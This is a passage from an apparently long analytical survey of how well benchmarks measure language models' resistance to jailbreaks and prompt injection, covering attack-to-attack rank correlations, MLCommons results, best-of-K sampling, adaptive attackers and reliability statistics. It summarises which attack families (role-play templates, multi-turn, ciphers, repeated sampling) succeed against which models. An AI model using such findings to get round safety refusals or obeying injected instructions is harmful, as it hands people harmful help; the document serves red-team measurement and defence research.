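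The attacks also fail a check on discriminant validity, because the models' order on plain requests predicts their order under an attack about as well as their order under a second attack does. The correlation between plain requests and an attack averages 0.71. With so few models, this can't show that plain refusal and resistance to attacks are the same property. The rates do differ. GPT-4o complied with fewer than 5% of the plain requests, but the attack that hides a request in a sequence succeeded against it on 82% of goals in a typical run.

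### Thirteen attacks on ten models

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger table, covering 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The average rank correlation across the 78 pairs of attacks is 0.49. The highest is 0.85 (interval 0.48 to 0.96), between an attack that breaks the request into pieces and one that uses persuasion. The correlation between a multi-turn attack and a cipher attack is close to zero, at −0.03 (interval −0.65 to 0.61). Even these two intervals overlap, so the average is more informative than any single pair.

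Most of the agreement comes from three models, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had average attack success rates of 17% to 24%, compared with 35% to 62% for the other seven. If we rank only those seven, the average correlation between attacks drops to 0.12. Some drop is inevitable without the best performers, but someone choosing among those seven would learn very little about a model's resistance to one attack from its results on another.

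The table also suggests that the seven attack types used by Xu and colleagues don't correspond to separate kinds of resistance. The types are based on an attack's main mechanism, such as rearranging text, using another language model to write prompts, or exploiting a particular flaw in a model's training. If each type tested its own kind of resistance, attacks of the same type should correlate more strongly than attacks of different types. But the nine same-type pairs have an average correlation of 0.52, barely above the 0.48 for the 69 mixed pairs. Two attacks that both exploit gaps in training, one with ciphers and one with little-used languages, correlate at only 0.24. Resistance may well still have several dimensions that don't match these types.

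Even the strongest models resist some attacks much better than others. One template-based attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1% of goals, while an attack that rewrites requests and sets them inside another task succeeded on 79.5%. Against Qwen2.5-Max, the same rewriting attack succeeded on 0% of goals and the multi-turn attack on 73%. Xu and colleagues could access Qwen2.5-Max only through its developer's service, so a filter there might explain the 0%.

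Newer models have uneven weaknesses too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models and counted an attempt as successful if at least four of five judges called the response harmful. An attack that searches through many variations succeeded in 5.02% to 8.75% of attempts, depending on the model. Persuasion in a single message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Success rates therefore differed between models by a factor of up to 18 for persuasion, but by less than two for the search attack.

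More models would make the correlations more precise. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models with 19 attacks, and it lists HarmBench's earlier comparison as covering 33 models and 18 attacks. The full *PandaGuard* results are public, so another researcher could repeat these calculations with almost five times as many models as Xu and colleagues had. Many of the 49 models belong to the same families, though, and the overall rates are low. The most successful attack had an average ASR of 24% and the next two had 15% and 13%, leaving many models with rates near zero.

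### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is more carefully documented than its predecessor, v0.5. It tested open-weight chat models selected by number of downloads, with at most one from each developer in each of two size classes. Eight models completed the test, three smaller and five larger.

The researchers selected the base prompts from a pool of about 12,000. They kept prompts that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely, and favoured those that most systems had handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 for each of 11 hazards, 264 in all. Each model received the prompts both on their own and with known single-message attacks applied. The researchers implemented twelve attacks but excluded one from the analysis because of a problem with the judge.

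Language models scored each response from 0 to 2 on how far it condoned the harmful act, and from 0 to 2 on how much it helped someone carry out the act. For most hazards, a response counted as unsafe if it scored 2 on either scale, so it could be unsafe for condoning violence even if it gave no practical help.

The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase varied greatly between hazards.

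| Hazard | Change in points | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | +15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | +14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | +11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | +9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | +9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | +8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | +8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
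| Hate | +4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | +2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | +1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Models gave the fewest unsafe responses to plain requests about violent crime and weapons, but the unsafe response rates for these two hazards rose the most under attack. The rates for all 11 hazards were then within eight percentage points of one another. A model's safe responses to plain requests about weapons are therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to disguised ones. The rates for plain requests come from only 192 responses per hazard (24 prompts to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crime is three unsafe responses. The apparent improvement on sexual content is smaller than the standard error of its baseline, which is about 2.9 points.

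The type of attack mattered more than the type of hazard. Role-play and template attacks led to unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that demand a particular output structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes of wording or spelling each led to unsafe responses between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, hardly more often than plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may not have understood the encoded requests, in which case the low rates reflect limited capability rather than safety.

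MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results for each type of attack because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error. The published results therefore can't show whether models rank in the same order of resistance from one attack to another, although the unpublished data could.

### Three models that looked safer under attack

The increase came mostly from the three smaller models, which rose by about 21 points on average. This implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped to generate one of the attacks and to choose the settings for others, so its increase may be too high. Among the larger models, GPT-OSS 120B rose by 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests.

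Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but say they can't tell from their data which is right. The models may have failed to decode or follow the altered prompts. The judge may have misunderstood unusual responses and marked harmful ones as safe. Or the models may have detected the attack and refused because of it. That would make them resistant in practice, but they might be reacting to the attack's appearance rather than the harmful request inside it. A model trained to refuse this way could do well against every familiar attack and still fail against a new one.

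A straightforward test of this explanation is to put harmless requests inside the same attacks. A model that refuses those too is reacting to the attack format rather than the request inside it. MLCommons says it may measure the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

The judge's errors make the results harder to interpret. Against human labels, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These rates can't apply to the main test, because the judge would then have marked at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all were safe, and the benchmark reported only 18.65%. The most likely reason is that the human-labelled set had a larger share of confusing responses than the main test, where many responses must have been obvious refusals. The human-labelled set contained 859 responses to only 15 base prompts and left out two of the attacks.

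The two error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's scores, and they don't show whether the judge's accuracy varied between models. The human labels also have limits. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), but only moderately on the two scales it was based on (0.54 and 0.63). Only one person labelled each remaining response.

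### One attack with many settings

An attack is often a whole family of procedures. The person using it may have to choose a template, a number of rounds or a number of worked examples, and the ASR can depend heavily on those choices. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), published in May, the researchers propose two measures to report alongside the best result. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

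VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

where the mean is over all the settings tested. A value of 0 means that every setting works equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best one is exceptional. Union Coverage is the share of goals for which at least one setting works.

The researchers tried nine settings of an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to the target model, and 36 settings of an attack that teaches the target model an invented code. Both attacks used the same 100 goals from HarmBench, and each attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those goals on which the attack succeeded.

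| Attack | Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Invented code | Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Invented code | Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Invented code | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Which of two models is easier to jailbreak can depend on the attack. Qwen3 was easier to jailbreak than Mistral in all nine settings of the rewriting attack, but Mistral was easier to jailbreak with the invented code by every measure in the table, perhaps because the much smaller Qwen model struggled to learn the code. Two models can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is worth checking in more models.

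Both measures depend on which settings the researcher includes. Adding a dozen useless settings would lower the mean and raise VSM without changing the attack. Union Coverage can only rise with more settings, partly because each one is another attempt.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate in Union Coverage. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the judge recorded about 97 successes in 3,600 responses, spread over 43 goals. A judge that wrongly flagged 2.7% of responses could have produced all of them. The 43% figure might be right, but it needs human review before it is treated as the share of goals on which the model is vulnerable.

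### Would the same training produce the same weaknesses?

A model's weaknesses may not even follow from how its developer trained it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models. They began with three models for each of 25 collections of training text. The three had been trained from scratch on the same text, and differed only in their random starting point and the order of the text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They sent each of the resulting models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 responses to each prompt, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

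They then correlated these rates across prompts to test whether two models fail on the same jailbreaks, correcting for random variation in the responses.

| What the two models share | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Any two models agree to a fair extent because some prompts are stronger than others against any target. But models from the same run agree much more than models from different runs, and using the same text increases agreement only a little. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same random seed on different hardware, the new models resembled those from the original run only slightly more than models from a different seed did.

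A single level of resistance can't easily explain this. If one number per model determined which prompts worked, any two models with the same number would fail on the same prompts, apart from chance. But the researchers could use a model's pattern of failures to identify its training run from among 75 every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. They also analyzed 1,212 prompts that combine 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests. After they removed the general strength of each template and the general difficulty of each request, the gap between same-run and different-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of what the related models share is therefore a tendency to fail on particular combinations of template and request.

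Overall failure rates depended most on the training text, which accounted for 49% of the variance. The training run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The most successful of the 91 templates was the same for 67% of pairs of models from the same training run, but for only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text. A developer might thus choose text that makes its models more resistant on average without controlling which attacks still succeed.

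The largest of these models has 1 billion parameters, and the effect may differ in models hundreds of times larger with far more safety training. The judge also recorded only whether a model refused, not whether it gave useful help, and it missed many refusals. The average failure rate was 52.8% by the judge's labels, but fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. The main finding held in a smaller check, in which two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Same-run pairs still agreed better, by 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294).

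### Shared weaknesses and shared mechanisms

Jailbreaks often transfer from one model to another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) examined 20 open models from three families, pairing each model as a source with every other model as a target, for 380 pairs. A jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target better when the two models had similar internal representations of text.

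*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) found that, across 79 models, those that responded alike also tended to have similar attack success rates (ASRs). Using these similarities improved estimates of a model's ASR by about 0.05 when the researchers had a very small sample of results for it, but by just 0.003 when the sample was ten times as large.

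We would expect both results whether models shared one mechanism that attacks defeat or a dozen unrelated weaknesses. Two near-copies of a model will have the same internal representations and ASR, and every jailbreak will transfer between them, even if role-play and ciphers succeed for different reasons. Transfer between similar models therefore shows that weaknesses have causes in the models' internals, but not that there is only one cause.

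Xu and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it processed successful prompts from different attacks. In an early layer, the prompts clustered by attack. In a later layer, prompts from all the attacks lay in one region, away from harmless prompts. This suggests that the model processes the attacks differently at first and then reaches a similar internal state. But that region might represent harmful content, an unusual style of prompt or something else jailbreaks have in common, and the comparison doesn't show that activity there causes the model to comply.

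Xu and colleagues examined a defence that reads a model's internal activity and blocks prompts that look like attacks. On both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, it removed at least 96% of successes for 11 of the 13 attacks, so most of them leave some detectable trace. It removed only 32% and 46% of successes for the multi-turn attack, and 20% and 49% for translation into little-used languages. Those two attacks may work through different internal features, or the detector may not have learned to recognise them. A detector can also learn several separate warning signs, so its success against the other 11 attacks doesn't prove that they share one.

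The most direct evidence comes from a defence that changes the model itself. Xu and colleagues retrained Llama and Mistral with a method called CircuitBreaker and repeated all 13 attacks. Every attack became less successful on both models, as expected if the retraining strengthened something that all the attacks have to overcome. However, the reductions ranged from 23% to 100% of the original success rate, and their order on one model was almost unrelated to their order on the other (rank correlation about −0.05). For example, the success rate of the attack that breaks requests into pieces fell by 97% on Llama and 23% on Mistral, while that of an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks fell by 29% on Llama and 80% on Mistral. Some of this inconsistency is noise, because several attacks rarely worked on Llama even before retraining.

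A partly shared mechanism, combined with weaknesses that depend on the attack and the model, would fit these results best. Studies of refusal inside models are also divided. Chang and colleagues describe one account that traces refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, others that find several dimensions, and another that finds that models represent refusal separately from harmfulness. Even the single-direction account would not make resistance a single property, because one refusal mechanism might fail to activate for many different reasons.

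## Do rankings survive more attempts and stronger attackers?

An attacker whose first request fails can send another, and a skilled one can study the refusal and change tactics. A ranking based on a fixed set of prompts, with a few responses to each, might not hold against such an attacker. Researchers have found clear reversals in the ranking of attacks as the number of attempts grows, but they have much less evidence on whether the ranking of models changes too.

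### How repeated attempts can reverse a ranking

Best-of-K scoring, unlike one-shot scoring, counts a success if at least one of K responses to a prompt is harmful. If each response to a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A test's success rate is the average of this quantity over all its prompts, so it depends on how p varies from prompt to prompt as well as on the average p. Suppose model A gives harmful help with probability 0.02 on every prompt, while model B does so with probability 0.5 on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest.

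| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Model A looks safer for up to five attempts, and model B from the sixth onwards. Both rankings are correct, because people who ask once will get harmful help more often from B, while a persistent attacker can get help with far more goals from A.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal of this kind between two attacks. They attacked GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 1,000 attempts per request. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters had a lower ASR on the first attempt than an attack that adds machine-generated suffixes, but a higher ASR by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the letter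 changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%.

To explain such differences, the researchers describe the spread of p across prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities that has two parameters, α and β. When K is large, this gives

ASR after K attempts ≈ 1 − c × K^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of goals that the attacker has not yet reached by 10^(−α). If α is 1, a tenth of those goals remain out of reach, and if α is 0.4, about 40% do. A low α means that many prompts have almost no chance of success, so the ASR climbs slowly. (One passage of the paper describes the effect of α the other way round, but the formula is clear.)

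The one-shot ASR is α/(α + β), which can be the same for models with very different values of α. For example, α = 1 with β = 19 and α = 0.2 with β = 3.8 both give 5%, so the two models look equally resistant on one-shot scores alone. After 100 attempts, the first model's ASR would be about 84% and the second's about 49%.

The ceiling effect returns when attackers get many attempts, because nearly every score is then close to 100%. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, random letter changes succeeded within 1,000 attempts on 93% of requests for GPT-4.1 mini and 98% for Llama. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on almost 100% for GPT-4.1 mini and 99% for Llama. Only the suffix attack clearly separated the models, with 75% for GPT-4.1 mini and 100% for Llama, and its makers had trained the suffix generator on an earlier Llama model.

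### Asking the same question again

Repeating a harmful request can succeed even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 plain harmful requests to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They drew 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. The one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 ASR rose steadily with randomness.

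The success rates for individual prompts explain the difference. With more randomness, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, fell for many prompts but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average. But over 49 attempts, a prompt whose p rises from 0 to 0.03 goes from certain failure to a 78% chance of at least one success.

The researchers also drew 50 responses from Llama 2 7B, using highly random sampling, to each of the 160 base prompts written by Chu and colleagues. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single response and 88% for the best of their 17 jailbreak methods, with most other methods below 60%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges and some of the prompts ask for nothing forbidden. Still, a jailbreak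 score based on 50 attempts may be due more to repetition than to the jailbreak.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B with 50 plain requests from AdvBench, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the fine-tuned classifier and 50% by the rubric judge. The researchers also read the responses informally themselves and estimated an ASR of about 42%.

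Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. More attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, it will record a success on 63% of goals after 100 responses, even if the model never gives harmful help. Best-of-K scores therefore need a more accurate judge than one-shot scores do. Still, even 42% is a large rise from zero.

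The same paper reports that two attacks on Vicuna 7B also swapped ranks, according to the rubric judge. An attack that uses nested fictional scenes succeeded on 32% of goals with one response per goal, while an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five responses per goal, the fictional scenes succeeded on 66% of goals and the rewriting on 16%. But they also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

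These experiments show that attack success rates, and rankings of attacks, can depend heavily on the number of attempts. None of them shows two models switching ranks. The experiments used small models, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023.

### Do models change places with more attempts?

The best published figures for several models at different numbers of attempts are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email, hoping the agent will obey them. The user has not asked for anything harmful, so these figures measure neither plain refusal nor jailbreak resistance. They serve here only as an example of what can happen to rankings when attackers try repeatedly.

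Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results at both one and 15 attempts for three models.

| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The order stays the same, and the gaps are large enough that somewhat more attempts seem unlikely to reverse it. An earlier benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan tested more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 still did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

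The effect of repeated attempts also can't be predicted from an average success rate alone. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%, which suggests that the model was much more vulnerable in some situations than in others, like model B in the invented example.

Results on prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks, even for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model on an external prompt injection benchmark, but reports that it responded badly to plain harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards, was the easiest to jailbreak of the three Claude models in the red-team study described earlier.

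Comparable curves showing how attack success grows with the number of attempts are scarce for jailbreaks, and few companies publish them even for prompt injection. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared four developers' prompt injection disclosures and found that only Anthropic showed this growth, while OpenAI gave a single score.

### The best attack or the average one?

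Many security researchers would object to average scores even if those scores agreed perfectly, because on the worst-case reading only the most effective available attack counts. Two benchmarks could each average over twenty well-known attacks and rank models in the same order, but both may have missed the attack that a determined person would use. In that case, the convergent validity of their average scores is no evidence about how secure any of the models is.

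Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences should be tested with adaptive attackers, who change their strategy to suit the defence and spend considerable resources on it. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and all of them failed. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. The fixed attacks could not have ranked the defences in those scenarios, because every defence would have had a perfect score.

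Adaptive testing can also change the ranking of defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of prompt injection defences on a small Qwen3 model. The most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average ASR of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks had ASRs of up to 50% against adaptive ones, worse than the average defence. On a Llama model, the average rise was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

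These studies compare defences rather than models. Cisco tested models with single-message attacks and with multi-turn attacks that revise the request as the conversation goes on. The 15 closed models it tested had ASRs of 2.19% to 64.91% under single-message attacks and 7.89% to 88.30% under multi-turn attacks. The ASRs of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were more than 54 points higher under multi-turn attacks, while those of all three Amazon Nova models were lower. For eight of the 15 models, the ASR changed by more than 15 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-message ASR, but its multi-turn ASR of 11.16% was not the lowest. Some of these changes may reflect how models handle long conversations in general rather than the attacker's ability to adapt.

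*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a red-team study of Claude models, used both fixed disguises and an adaptive search on two of the models. The disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, and the search in 8.5% and 5.0%. Fable 5 was more resistant to both, but its advantage shrank from a factor of more than four with the disguises to 1.7 with the search.

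Franco argues that most of the remaining advantage came from how often the models replied at all. Among prompts that drew a reply, the search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. These rates are useful for judging what happens once a model engages with a request. But an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply, so the original rates of 8.5% and 5.0% better measure how much harmful help the systems gave.

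The study also shows that a worst-case ranking can depend on the type of harm. Under adaptive search, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 had nearly identical overall ASRs, but for cybersecurity requests, the ASR was 11.4% for Opus 4.8 and 1.1% for Fable 5.1, so someone worried about cyberattacks should clearly prefer Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 is the better choice for someone worried about hate speech and harassment, since its ASR in the category that includes them was 8.0%, against 13.9% for Fable 5.1.

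Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, using a newer language model to write the attacks. If the newer model was a stronger attacker, it could have made Fable 5.1 look less resistant than it is. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly. Instead, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion rose about eighteenfold, while search became less successful on child-safety requests. The change of attacker is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but only retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker could show how large the difference between the models is.

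### Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes

Testers can eventually jailbreak practically every system, so a worst-case ranking has to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. Attackers have limited time, money and skill, and a company can suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. A tester can plot each model's attack success rate against effort and compare the curves. If one model's curve is lower at every level of effort, that model is more resistant. If the curves cross, as they do for models A and B, the tester has to say which level of effort the ranking is for.

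Nguyen and colleagues recommend such curves, and they are cheap to draw when effort means the number of attempts. Suppose that a tester has stored M responses to a prompt, s of them successful. The chance that a random selection of K of them includes a success is

1 − C(M − s, K) / C(M, K)

where C(M, K) is the number of ways of choosing K responses from M. One set of 100 responses thus gives the whole curve up to K = 100. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that the result describes a real attacker only if the attempts truly differ. A model that always answers the same prompt with the same words gives an attacker one attempt, however often the attacker sends it. The paper recommends checking how many of the stored responses are distinct.

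The same paper reports the expected number of attempts until the first success, (M + 1)/(s + 1), where M is the number of responses per prompt and s is the number of those that succeed. It takes the median over goals with at least one success. This measure is easy to understand but can mislead on its own. In the invented example, with 100 responses per prompt, the median is about 34 attempts for model A and 2 for model B. B looks much weaker because the measure leaves out the nine-tenths of goals on which B never fails. The median should be reported with the share of goals on which the attacker succeeded at least once.

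Testers who can't run thousands of attempts may want to predict the results from fewer. Feng and colleagues predicted ASRs at 1,000 attempts from only 100, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that any goal with no success in the first 100 attempts will never have one, was off by 12 points. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success doesn't follow the clean power law that such predictions assume, and links the departure to the limited size of the datasets. Predictions also go wrong if attacks can never succeed on some goals, because the basic formula implies that they eventually succeed on every goal. Feng and colleagues offer a version with a ceiling on the ASR for that case.

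The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort for skilled people, who learn from each failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak for a system. It counts an attack only if it reliably extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In the comparison mentioned earlier, where the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours, the two final attacks worked about equally well, so a worst-case ASR would have rated the two systems about the same. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the experts had to develop the seven-hour attack themselves. For more recent models from different companies, Davies reports times of about 30 minutes for some and five hours for others.

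The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the expert and can fall sharply once somebody publishes a working attack. Success may also grow differently with effort for automated attackers than for people. In Franco's study, about half of the successes of adaptive search against the two Fable models came at the first of three steps, and further steps added less and less. That result is little evidence of what a person might achieve in seven hours.

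People may disagree about whether a first success has occurred. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The time to first success was either very short or still unknown, depending on whose definition of a jailbreak is used.

It is hard to tell whether ranking systems by the effort needed to jailbreak them gives the same order as fixed benchmarks. The Institute doesn't name the systems it compares, so no one can match its times with benchmark scores. The FAR.AI leaderboard names its systems, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were far more expensive to jailbreak than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Cisco's multi-turn results for earlier models split the same four developers the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 11% and GPT-5.4 had one of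 25%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were both above 56%. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also had ASRs below 3% against Cisco's single-message attacks.

Fixed tests and measures of attacker effort therefore seem to agree roughly on which developers lead, though the comparison covers only four developers and uses different versions of their models. Each company's spending on safeguards could again explain the agreement. Fixed tests are less useful for judging the gap between two leading models. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were half a point apart under single-message attacks but more than 13 points apart under multi-turn attacks.

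## How could a dependable resistance score be built?

A tester who can collect only a few hundred responses per model has to decide how to divide them among attacks and prompts, and how many judges to use. Generalizability theory helps with this choice before the main test. The tester runs a small pilot, estimates how much variance each source contributes, and calculates the G that a larger design would give.

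The formula given earlier had terms for prompts and judges. Attacks need a term too. In a crossed design, every model faces every attack on every prompt, and every judge marks every response, which gives

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × attack)/A + V(model × judge)/J + V(model × prompt)/P + V(rest)/(A × J × P)]

where A, J and P are the numbers of attacks, judges and prompts. V(model × attack) is large when models change places from one attack to the next.

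### Why more prompts cannot repair a test with one attack

As an invented example, suppose a pilot study with graded harm scores gives variances of 0.04 for model, 0.06 for model × attack, 0.02 for model × judge, 0.03 for model × prompt and 0.20 for the rest.

| Attacks | Judges | Prompts | Responses per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
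| 1 | 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 200 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 200 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.76 |

The first row is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.00015 + 0.001). The two terms that depend on prompts are tiny, so using ten times as many prompts changes almost nothing. The 0.06 is divided only by the number of attacks, so more prompts don't reduce it. If a model is unusually weak against the chosen attack, extra prompts just measure that weakness more precisely. For example, Llama 2 did badly against an attack that Luo and Han had generated partly on Llama 2, and thousands more prompts would have confirmed that result without showing how the model fares against other attacks.

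Spreading the same 200 responses over ten attacks raises G from 0.33 to 0.58, and then having two more judges mark the stored responses raises it to 0.73. Reaching 0.8, which Anand treats as the conventional threshold, would take about 20 attacks with three judges or ten attacks with six judges, at 200 prompts.

These projections are somewhat optimistic. The formula includes all more complicated interactions in "the rest", which shrinks quickly. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy depends on the combination of model and attack, and adding prompts doesn't reduce that kind of variance. The formula also assumes that the attacks are a fair sample of the ones the claim covers. Ten rewordings of one role-play template count as little more than one attack, and no sample of published attacks can represent attacks that nobody has invented yet.

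A narrower claim needs a smaller test, as the two test kits showed. If the tester wants to know only about the one attack in the test, that attack's 0.06 becomes part of the signal, and the design in the first row has a G of about 0.83.

A buyer also can't use G to tell whether two particular models differ, so Anand uses the minimum detectable difference for that. It equals 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), where the error variance is everything in the denominator of G except V(model). In the example, two models tested with one attack, one judge and 200 prompts would have to differ by almost four times the standard deviation among models for the test to detect it. With ten attacks and three judges, they would have to differ by about 1.6 times the standard deviation. If models' levels follow a normal curve, only about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs differ by that much, so even this test, with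 a G of 0.76, would leave most pairs unranked.

Published results give a rough check on these numbers. With the invented variances, two attacks marked by the same judge would correlate at about 0.5 across models. The 13 attacks in Xu and colleagues' table have an average correlation of 0.49. The reliability of an average over k attacks is roughly

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where r is the average correlation between attacks. This leaves out disagreement between judges. With r at 0.49, five attacks are enough to pass 0.8. Among the seven models left after removing the three strongest, r was only 0.12, and a tester would need about 30 attacks. A small set of attacks may thus be enough to separate well-protected models from the others, while ranking the others takes a far larger one.

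### What pilot studies have found

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a pilot of this kind on AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark of plain requests. Three language models judged 141 responses from four AI models, following several wordings of the grading instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Rewording the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but it affected some judges more than others, which added 12.4%.

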